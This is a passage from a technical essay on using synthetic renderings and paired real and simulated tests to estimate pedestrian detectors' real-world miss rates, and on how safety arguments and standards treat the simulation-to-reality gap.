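If the detector instead misses both versions in 2.9% of scenes, Var(r − s) drops to 0.0119 and the interval narrows to ± 0.49 points, which is as precise as about 6,200 real tests. The two cases have the same miss rates, gap and number of images, and differ only in the agreement on individual scenes.

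For yes-or-no results, Var(r − s) is the disagreement (the share of scenes in which the detector misses the person in only one of the two versions) minus the square of the gap. Even an unlimited number of synthetic scenes would give only the precision of about 2,570 real tests in the first case and 6,450 in the second. Agreement is also limited, because even if every synthetic miss were also a real one, the detector would still miss 1% of people only in the real version. The 100,000 scenes could therefore give at most the precision of about 7,300 real tests.

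The correction can also make the estimate less precise. If the detector misses both versions in only 1% of scenes, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 1,520 real tests, although the manufacturer has already paid for 2,000.

### Giving the synthetic results less weight

A weight prevents most of this loss. Suppose the detector misses 3% of people in the large synthetic test but 3.4% of the copies in the pairs. The pairs probably contain slightly harder scenes than usual, so the real miss rate measured on them is probably too high as well. The weight λ determines how far to lower it:

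weighted estimate = average of r over the pairs + λ × (average of s over the N scenes − average of s over the pairs)

A weight of 1 gives the corrected estimate from before, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The best weight is

λ = Cov(r, s) ÷ ((1 + n/N) × Var(s))

where Cov(r, s), the covariance, measures how strongly real and synthetic misses go together. With this weight, and with ρ for the correlation between r and s, the variance is

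Var(r) ÷ n × (1 − ρ² × N ÷ (N + n))

These are the results for the example, with precision given as the equivalent number of real tests:

| Both versions missed | Correlation | Precision without weight | Best weight | Precision with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% of scenes | 0.26 | 1,520 | 0.30 | 2,150 |
| 2.0% of scenes | 0.56 | 2,520 | 0.63 | 2,900 |
| 2.9% of scenes | 0.83 | 6,150 | 0.94 | 6,210 |

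Because the formula squares the correlation, moderate agreement brings only a small gain. Rosenzweig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between a network's scores for people in photographs and its scores for people in generated images with the same layout. If misses were correlated that strongly, even an unlimited synthetic test would help only about as much as doubling the number of real tests.

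In practice the manufacturer has to estimate the best weight from the pairs. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, call this power tuning and describe it as essentially never worse than using the real data alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples. With n pairs of normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed 1 ÷ √(n − 2) before tuning helps, which is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.02 for 2,000. Misses are not normally distributed, and a weight based on 2,000 pairs may depend on a few dozen scenes in which the detector missed both versions.

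Mani and colleagues also find that intervals tend to be too narrow when the same pairs determine both the weight and the uncertainty. To correct this, they split the pairs in half, estimate a weight on each half, apply each weight to the other half and average the two results.

### An old method with a new source of predictions

Statisticians call s a control variate, a quantity that is easy to measure and helps estimate the average of a harder-to-measure one because the two vary together. Survey researchers have long used the same arithmetic to combine a small survey with information they already have about the whole population. According to Mani and colleagues, the unweighted version is the difference estimator from survey research, and the weighted version is the generalized regression estimator.

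Angelopoulos and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. A scientist has a few measured outcomes and many predictions from a model, and uses the measured cases to correct the average prediction. The method needs no assumption about how good the predictions are. For a pedestrian detector, the "prediction" is the detector's result on the synthetic copy.

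The method requires the predictions to be independent of the data used for the correction. If a team adjusts its renderer until the detector's results match on 300 pairs, it needs other pairs for the correction, because the gap and the disagreement will look smaller on those 300 than they really are.

### Savings in robot and driving tests

The first careful applications to simulation come from robotics. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 real objects with simulated copies, and up to 700 more simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. With a different control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just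 over 20%. When they left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

According to the variance formula, a correlation of 0.72 should reduce the number of real tests needed by nearly half. Badithela and colleagues got a smaller reduction, probably because they used no weight and because their intervals are valid for small samples, which makes the intervals wider. Their additional simulated objects also came from a library of 3D models, not from the collection that supplied the real objects. The guarantee therefore holds only if the two collections are equally difficult, which is doubtful.

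The savings in driving look much larger. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections. It used 138 real drives, neural reconstructions of the same scenes, and 781 more simulated drives. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives.

A detector's real and simulated results are unlikely to correlate as strongly as distances between vehicles do. The distances should be similar because the reconstruction takes the other vehicles' positions from the recording and the same driving software controls the car in both versions. But whether a detector misses someone can depend on small details of that person's appearance, which the reconstruction may not reproduce. A second experiment in *Sim2Val* used a cheap simulation to predict the results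 of a more expensive one. The correlation was only about 0.43 for the share of drives that came within a second of a collision. With that experiment's 565 pairs and 1,320 extra simulations, the formula gives a variance reduction of about 13%.

Luo and colleagues also tested a walking robot whose real and simulated errors had a correlation of only 0.07. They improved the correlation by training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one. They report that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but their variances, 2.048 before and 1.926 after, imply only about 6% more. The larger figure seems to leave out the pairs of real and simulated tests they used to train the network.

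Badithela and colleagues criticise the intervals in *Sim2Val* for relying on a variance estimated from the pairs, because that estimate can be too low in a small sample. In their experiments, these intervals missed the true value more often as the number of simulations grew. A safety team should therefore prefer a method whose intervals are valid for the number of pairs it has.

### Doing without pairs

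Pairs can take a lot of work to build. Gaidon and colleagues needed about one person-day to build each copied video. At that rate, 2,000 independent pairs would take 2,000 person-days, and with the 2% overlap in the example they would save only about 500 real tests. Neural reconstruction reduces the work needed to make copies.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copy with a network that predicts a test's result from the camera image, the car's motion and other easily collected information. The network can be trained on data from other countries or earlier software. One experiment estimated how far a planned path in Germany would be from the path actually driven. Training on results from the United States helped to reduce the variance by 15% to 20%, which is like having 18% to 25% more German tests. Another experiment used a simulator in place of the real world. With 200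 tests of the latest driving software and 5,000 of earlier versions, the method reduced the variance by 38.4%, which is like having about 325 tests of the latest version.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators only to choose bets on the results of real tests. For every possible miss rate, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each real test, it uses the simulators' predictions to set the direction and size of a bet against that miss rate. If the money reaches 20 units, the program rules out that miss rate at 95% confidence, and the miss rates that remain form the confidence interval. Only real results determine whether a bet wins, so a bad simulator can make the interval wider but not invalid. In tests on artificial data and several robots, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those from other methods,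 and about two-thirds as wide when there were at most 30 real tests.

Even with a perfect simulator, this method is still subject to the limit for real tests without a miss. After each real test in which the detector finds the person, the largest permitted bet against a miss rate of p multiplies the money by 1 ÷ (1 − p). After 300 such tests, the money can reach 20 only for miss rates above about 1%.

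This problem is easy to overlook with the ordinary variance formula. If a detector misses one real person in 10,000, 2,000 pairs have an 82% chance of containing no real miss. If the copies also contain none, the estimated Var(r − s) is zero and the interval looks extremely narrow. The pairs support an upper limit of only about 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%.

These driving experiments measured distances, planned paths and near-collisions. None estimated how often a detector misses pedestrians, so it remains unknown how many real tests a large synthetic test could replace for a pedestrian detector.

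### Pairs that do not represent the road

The correction is reliable only if the pairs are representative of the ODD. Suppose an ODD is half day and half night, and the synthetic miss rate is 3% in both. The real miss rate is 4% by day and 8% at night, for an average of 6%. If all the pairs come from daytime drives, the corrected estimate is 4%. Adding more daytime pairs would narrow the interval around 4% without moving the estimate closer to 6%.

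A team can still collect more pairs at night or in rain, as long as it knows the probability of selecting each scene and weights the results accordingly. The KI Absicherung test plan does not give these probabilities. *Sim2Val* also assumes random sampling, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real data collection often favours interesting or safety-critical scenes.

The mix of synthetic scenes must also match the conditions in which the car will drive. *X4Val* may train its predictor on any data, but every scene in the final estimate must come from those conditions. A scene generator that sets the number of people on the road arbitrarily does not meet this requirement. Recorded movements of road users, such as those that DLR searched for critical situations, could supply a more realistic mix. Rendering a scene that a car's camera has already recorded adds little, because the team can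 label the photograph and run the detector on it.

Video makes it easy to count the same evidence many times. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) study television news, where a program identifies politicians on screen. The 95% confidence intervals that treated related images as independent contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Suppose 2,000 pairs consist of 20 frames from each of 100 encounters, and the results within an encounter have a correlation of 0.5. These pairs provide only as much information as 2,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 190, independent pairs. Broska and Howes give a formula that accounts for such groups, but a team would usually learn more from a few frames of many encounters.

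### Conditions without a real counterpart

If no pair shows a pedestrian in fog, the correction for fog is unknown. If fog makes up 2% of encounters, the detector could miss every pedestrian in fog, which would add two percentage points to the overall miss rate. The manufacturer has to either include those two points in its limit, exclude fog from the claim, or collect pairs in fog.

Rarer dangers hardly affect the overall miss rate. If children running out from behind parked cars make up one encounter in 10,000, missing every one of them would raise that rate by only 0.01 percentage points. A detector could therefore meet a claimed miss rate for the whole ODD without ever detecting these children. Showing separately that it misses fewer than 1% of them would take about 300 real encounters of this kind without a miss, which no test team can stage.

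Simulation can still help decide which real tests to run. To find failures, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses control variates to estimate how badly a system will do in one small region of possible scenarios at a time. This method suits a failure-finding claim, which needs only one confirmed real failure and no random sample.

### After a detector update

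A correction for the difference between synthetic and real miss rates applies only to the version of the detector it was measured on. Suppose developers add renderings to the training data, and the detector's miss rate falls from 3% to 1% in synthetic tests but stays at 4% in real ones. If the manufacturer adds the old correction of one percentage point to the new synthetic rate, it will estimate a real miss rate of 2%, half the true value.

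For tests on single images, the team can easily fix this by running the new detector on both images of every old pair, since the photographs and labels have not changed. This works only if the developers have not used those pairs to train the detector or to choose between versions; otherwise the results will be too favourable. In closed-loop tests, the new detector may change how the car moves, so the team has to repeat the real drives as well.

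The update may also change how well the simulator predicts individual misses, and therefore how many real tests the synthetic scenes replace. A few new pairs will not show whether it has, because telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands. The manufacturer should therefore recalculate the interval from the new detector's results on the pairs and not assume that 2,000 pairs are still equivalent to 6,200 real tests.

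## How a safety argument carries a synthetic result to the road

A manufacturer without enough pairs of real and synthetic results cannot calculate a real miss rate, so it has to get from the simulator to the road by argument. Written out roughly as in GSN, the argument has three supporting claims and a conclusion:

1. In the synthetic test, the detector missed at most 3% of pedestrians.
2. The synthetic scenes represent the ODD.
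3. In the ODD, the real miss rate is at most two percentage points above the synthetic one.
4. Therefore the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians on the road.

A GSN diagram would show the conclusion as the top goal. The test report supports the first claim. The team has to compare the people, weather, light and positions in its scenes with those on the roads where the car will drive to support the second. The third claim limits the gap between simulation and reality, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

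The gap is small enough if it is no larger than the difference between the requirement and the synthetic result, which here is two points. If the detector had missed 4.8% of pedestrians in the synthetic test, a gap of half a point would be too large. A renderer can therefore be good enough to test one detector but not another that only just meets its requirement.

### The gap as an assumption and as a goal

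When an engineer enters the third claim as an assumption, without support, the argument shows only that the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians on the road *if* the gap is at most two points. The argument can be valid and still not be evidence about any real street. Nobody on the project has the job of measuring the gap, so if the assumption is false, the team may learn this only from accidents.

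If the claim is a goal, the team has to support it. That means choosing a measure, setting a limit before the test, collecting real data, and reporting the result even if it is bad. The team also has to repeat the measurement when it changes the detector, the camera or the renderer.

Some assumptions in a safety case are harmless because another part of the project checks them. It is risky to assume that the gap between synthetic and real results is small, because measured gaps vary widely between detectors and scenes. The SMIRK team did not need this assumption because it restricted the ODD to its simulator, and the KI Absicherung partners did not claim a complete proof of safety for any detector. A manufacturer that wants to sell a car cannot take either approach.

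*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) separates confidence in a safety argument's context, in its evidence, and in the inference from the evidence to the claim. A wrong description of the operational design domain is a fault in the context, and a scoring program that miscounts misses is a fault in the evidence. The gap between synthetic and real data affects the inference, and rendering more images cannot strengthen it. The paper notes that synthetic data can reduce labelling errors but may not match the operating environment, and so "requires additional argumentation".

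### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as its engineers designed it but the design has limits, such as a detector that cannot cope with low sun. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that the standard requires acceptance criteria for each safety goal. It also requires validation targets, measurable values that help show that a system meets those criteria. Burton points out that even a failure rate measured in representative tests is only a proxy for the rate in operation, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs. Burton expects such test results will usually not be enough on their own. A miss rate measured on synthetic data is less direct evidence still, because it is a proxy for the rate that representative tests would measure.

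The standard also directs developers to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a limit of the system. Rendered scenes suit this task much better, because the search does not depend on how often each condition occurs.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It concentrates on principles for building a safety argument specific to each project because, according to its introduction, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. It has a clause on virtual and physical testing. According to Ansys, a simulation company, it lists representativeness and fidelity among the properties of data that developers should consider, and suggests synthetic test cases as one method of validation. ISO has already marked the specification for revision.

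Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists the requirements on data in more detail. Developers must find shortcomings in a dataset that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement, and specify how to prevent or reduce them. They must also be able to trace each requirement on the data to a safety requirement. For example, if a dataset lacks real images of children at dusk, an obvious remedy is to render some. But if the rendered children differ from real ones in a way that matters to the detector, that is a new shortcoming, and the same analysis must cover it.

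UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, covers the effects of imprecise, inaccurate or incomplete simulation models (UL, 2023). The manufacturer has to consider these effects and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. It may exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but then it has to argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a manufacturer that excludes snow still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast, for instance by showing that the car can stop safely in its lane and that this will rarely happen. A manufacturer that cannot show how its detector performs at dusk would similarly have to justify what the car does when a traffic jam keeps it on the road after sunset.

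These documents all move towards treating the third claim as something to demonstrate rather than assume, but UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 leave each project to decide how large a gap is acceptable. UL states that its standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. EU approval rules likewise leave the manufacturer to propose the tolerance. ISO is preparing a further standard, now at the final-draft stage, on whether virtual test environments adequately represent real ones. It does not cover how to validate individual models such as sensor models, so testers will have to look elsewhere for a way to validate a simulated camera.

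### Realism, expert judgement and mixed training

The most intuitive reason to believe the gap is small is that the renderings look real. As Cheng and colleagues proved, this is enough only if the detector is robust to the remaining differences, and neural networks often are not.

Without that robustness, realism is weak support. Even on the physically based renderings of flat traffic signs, a classifier trained on photographs showed a ten-point difference in accuracy, though some of that may come from harder conditions rather than appearance. *PASS* (2026), which describes a simulator for aircraft approaching a runway, warns that a plausible look cannot establish a simulation's credibility, and that a low overall distance between real and simulated images does not show that each category of scene is right.

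Expert judgement works best for finding what a set of scenes leaves out or gets visibly wrong. The SMIRK team noticed that its simulator had no girls, which no measure of image distance would have revealed. The judgement is more difficult in Hawkins's worked example, which concerns a traffic-sign detector. Its dataset has about 52,000 photographs from German roads, but too few were taken in heavy rain. The developers add fog with a simple formula and rain and glare with generative AI, then check a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy.

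Random sampling is a sound way to check for faults that people can see. If reviewers find no faulty image in a sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the images contain a fault they would have recognised. They would recognise garbled lettering on a sign, but probably not a slightly wrong texture in the rain, even if it changed the detector's response completely.

The same example includes a test in simulated fog, meant to show that the detector spots stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. The chosen detector met its target mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5. This result cannot yet support a comparison with a driver in real fog, because the haze setting has not been matched to a visibility in metres. The example teaches the method, and a real project would have to film signs in fog to find out which visibility the setting corresponds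 to.

Developers also mix real and synthetic images in training. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar et al., 2025) proposes filling gaps in real datasets with synthetic images and training on both, because a detector trained on synthetic images alone may not work well on real ones. If the resulting detector does well on real test images, that is direct evidence, and developers don't need an argument about the gap between synthetic and real images for the conditions tested.

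However, training on both real and rendered images can make a synthetic *test* weaker evidence, because the detector may have learned how the renderer draws people. If the real training images show only adults in daylight and the rendered ones show children at dusk, the team has no real data on children at dusk, even though it used real data throughout the project.

### Two requirements from a driverless train

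*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the clearest examples of treating the gap as a goal. Its case study is a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track, from safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train. The team starts with a list of known problems with AI, such as inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. It breaks each problem down into goals and sets a yes-or-no requirement for each goal. If a requirement isn't met, the team improves the system or the data and measures again.

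For synthetic data, Schnitzer and colleagues set two goals: the network should perform about equally well on real and synthetic images, and it should "perceive" them in about the same way. The requirements are

|PI(real) − PI(synthetic)| ≤ ε₁

Δ(activations on real images, activations on synthetic images) ≤ ε₂

PI is the average performance, here the mean IoU between the predicted and the labelled track. For the second requirement, the team runs the network on both datasets, records the activations (the values its neurons compute) in chosen layers, and calculates a distance Δ between the two distributions of activations. A group with expertise in AI, safety and railways sets the limits ε₁ and ε₂ in advance. Schnitzer and colleagues added the second requirement because the first depends heavily on which datasets the team compares.

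This is an improvement on an unsupported assumption. Average scores are useful for exposing an unsuitable synthetic test. If the two datasets match in content but their scores are far apart, something is wrong with the renderings or the labels. Comparing activations has the further advantage of needing no labels, so a team could compare its rendered scenes with thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings.

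Both requirements can nevertheless hold while the network fails on an important group of scenes. An invented example with a pedestrian detector shows how. The real and synthetic datasets have the same mix of pedestrians, and 1% of them are half-hidden children at dusk:

| Pedestrians | Share | Synthetic miss rate | Real miss rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden children at dusk | 1% | 10% | 70% | +60 |
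| Everyone else | 99% | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| All | 100% | 4.06% | 4.66% | +0.6 |

With a limit of one percentage point, the detector meets the first requirement. Moustafa and colleagues write a network's overall risk as the sum of each group's risk weighted by its share, and the gap can be written the same way. A group with share p can therefore have a gap of up to ε₁ ÷ p when the gap for everyone else is zero. For a limit of one point and a share of 1%, that is 100 points, so the requirement does not restrict the gap for these children. Gaps of opposite sign in two larger groups can also cancel, as they did on the Virtual KITTI drives.

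The second requirement has the same weakness. Suppose the activations for half-hidden children at dusk do not overlap at all between real and synthetic images, while those for all other pedestrians have identical distributions. The total variation distance, a standard choice for Δ, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Here it would be 0.01, well within a limit of 0.05. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, and some distances are more sensitive to rare differences. Even with such a distance, similar activations do not guarantee similar outputs.

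The obvious remedy is to apply both requirements to each group separately. Elsewhere in the case study, Schnitzer and colleagues set a separate performance limit for each difficult condition in the ODD, such as bad weather or dust on the lens, but they set only an overall limit for the gap. Separate limits on the gap would need real images from every group, and developers use synthetic data because they lack real images of some groups. Schnitzer and colleagues give railway accidents as an example. Without real images of a situation, the team cannot calculate PI(real) for it and can only argue by analogy that the gap is small there because it is small on ordinary scenes.

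Their test for difficult conditions has this problem too. Real images of those conditions are scarce, so the team simulates the conditions by altering ordinary photographs, for instance by changing the brightness. Schnitzer and colleagues note that someone then has to justify treating the altered images as realistic, and they refer back to the discussion of the gap. The limit for each condition therefore depends on an overall comparison that may not include that condition.

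A smaller problem is that the first requirement treats false alarms and false confidence alike. A safety argument mainly needs a limit on how much better the network does on synthetic images than on real ones.

Schnitzer and colleagues say that meeting these particular requirements may not show that the problem is absent, and that their case study only illustrates how to derive evidence. They require the datasets to match in other respects, such as weather, and to be large enough for statistically significant results. They add that dealing with every concern on the list would still not give an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

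### A child behind a parked van at dusk

How much support the third claim needs depends on what the manufacturer wants to conclude. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h at dusk and a child steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead. The car needs about 22 metres to stop, by Feifel and colleagues' estimate, so it has three metres, or a little over a third of a second, to detect the child. The developers render 1,000 versions of the scene with different children, clothes, vans and light. The detector misses the child in 180 of them, mostly when a child in a dark coat is next to a dark van.

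The developers first have to decide how much of the child must be visible before a miss counts. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample requirement that a dataset include pedestrians only if no more than 70% of the body is hidden. The rule is reasonable for labelling, but it would exclude images of the child just coming into view beside the van, when detection would help most. In this example, the child is half visible in every image.

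The developers suspect that the detector can miss a real child in a dark coat beside a dark van at dusk. They need one real case to establish this failure-finding claim. The scene is dangerous only when the car is moving, so they can park it, have a child stand beside the van, and take photographs with the car's own camera. If the detector misses the child in a photograph, the claim is true. Whether the 1,000 renderings represent the ODD and how large the gap is do not matter, because the developers used the renderings only to decide where to look.

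One miss proves that the failure happens, but not that it is common. A detection does not prove that the renderings were misleading. Even if the real miss rate were also 18%, ten independent photographs would contain no miss about one time in seven. The developers should therefore photograph the combinations that did worst in the simulator instead of typical ones. For a different failure, in which a detector mistakes shadows for obstacles, Abbaspour and colleagues similarly recommend that developers create synthetic images of the problem and also test on real recordings known to contain it.

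**A comparison claim.** The developers also render the scene at noon, and the detector misses 6% of the children, compared with 18% at dusk. They want to conclude that dusk is harder on real streets too. The real difference is

real dusk − real noon = (synthetic dusk − synthetic noon) + (gap at dusk − gap at noon)

The synthetic difference is 12 points, so the order holds unless the gap at noon is at least 12 points larger than the gap at dusk. This is a much weaker condition than requiring a small gap, but it can fail. If the renderer leaves out the hard shadows beside a van at noon, the synthetic noon scenes may be too easy. With a gap of 15 points at noon and none at dusk, the real miss rates would be 21% at noon and 18% at dusk, and the developers would have the order backwards.

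Comparing two detectors carries the same risk, especially if only one of them has trained on images from this renderer. The experiments with neural reconstructions included two detectors that did almost equally well on photographs but differed by nearly nine points on renderings. A fairly small set of photographs can help, because both detectors can process the same ones and only those on which they disagree matter. If two equally good detectors disagree on five independent photographs, the chance that a given one is right all five times is 1 in 32. Telling the detectors apart takes more photographs when their accuracy is closer.

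**A rate claim.** The developers retrain the detector, and it now finds the child in all of 3,000 new, independent renderings. They want to claim it misses fewer than 1% of real children who step out in this way. The synthetic result limits the synthetic miss rate to about 0.1%, so they have to show that the gap *for these scenes* is no more than 0.9 percentage points. A small average gap over all pedestrians would not show this. To support the claim, they would still need about 300 independent real encounters without a miss.

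The parked car can supply part of this evidence. If the detector finds 300 different children in 300 photographs beside different vans, the developers can claim a miss rate below 1% for photographs of that kind. But the developers chose the evenings and the places, and the children stood still and knew where to stand. A child who runs into the road may be leaning forward, blurred by motion, or visible only from the shoulders up. The staged photographs therefore also have a gap, which is probably smaller than that of the renderings, but no one has measured how large it could be.

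If a manufacturer cannot close the gap between its synthetic evidence and its claim about the road, it can make the car depend less on that claim. If the car slows down beside parked vans at dusk, it needs less distance to stop, and the detector has more images in which to find a child. The manufacturer can then rely on a weaker claim about detection, but it must also show that the car recognises parked vans and poor light reliably enough to slow down in time.
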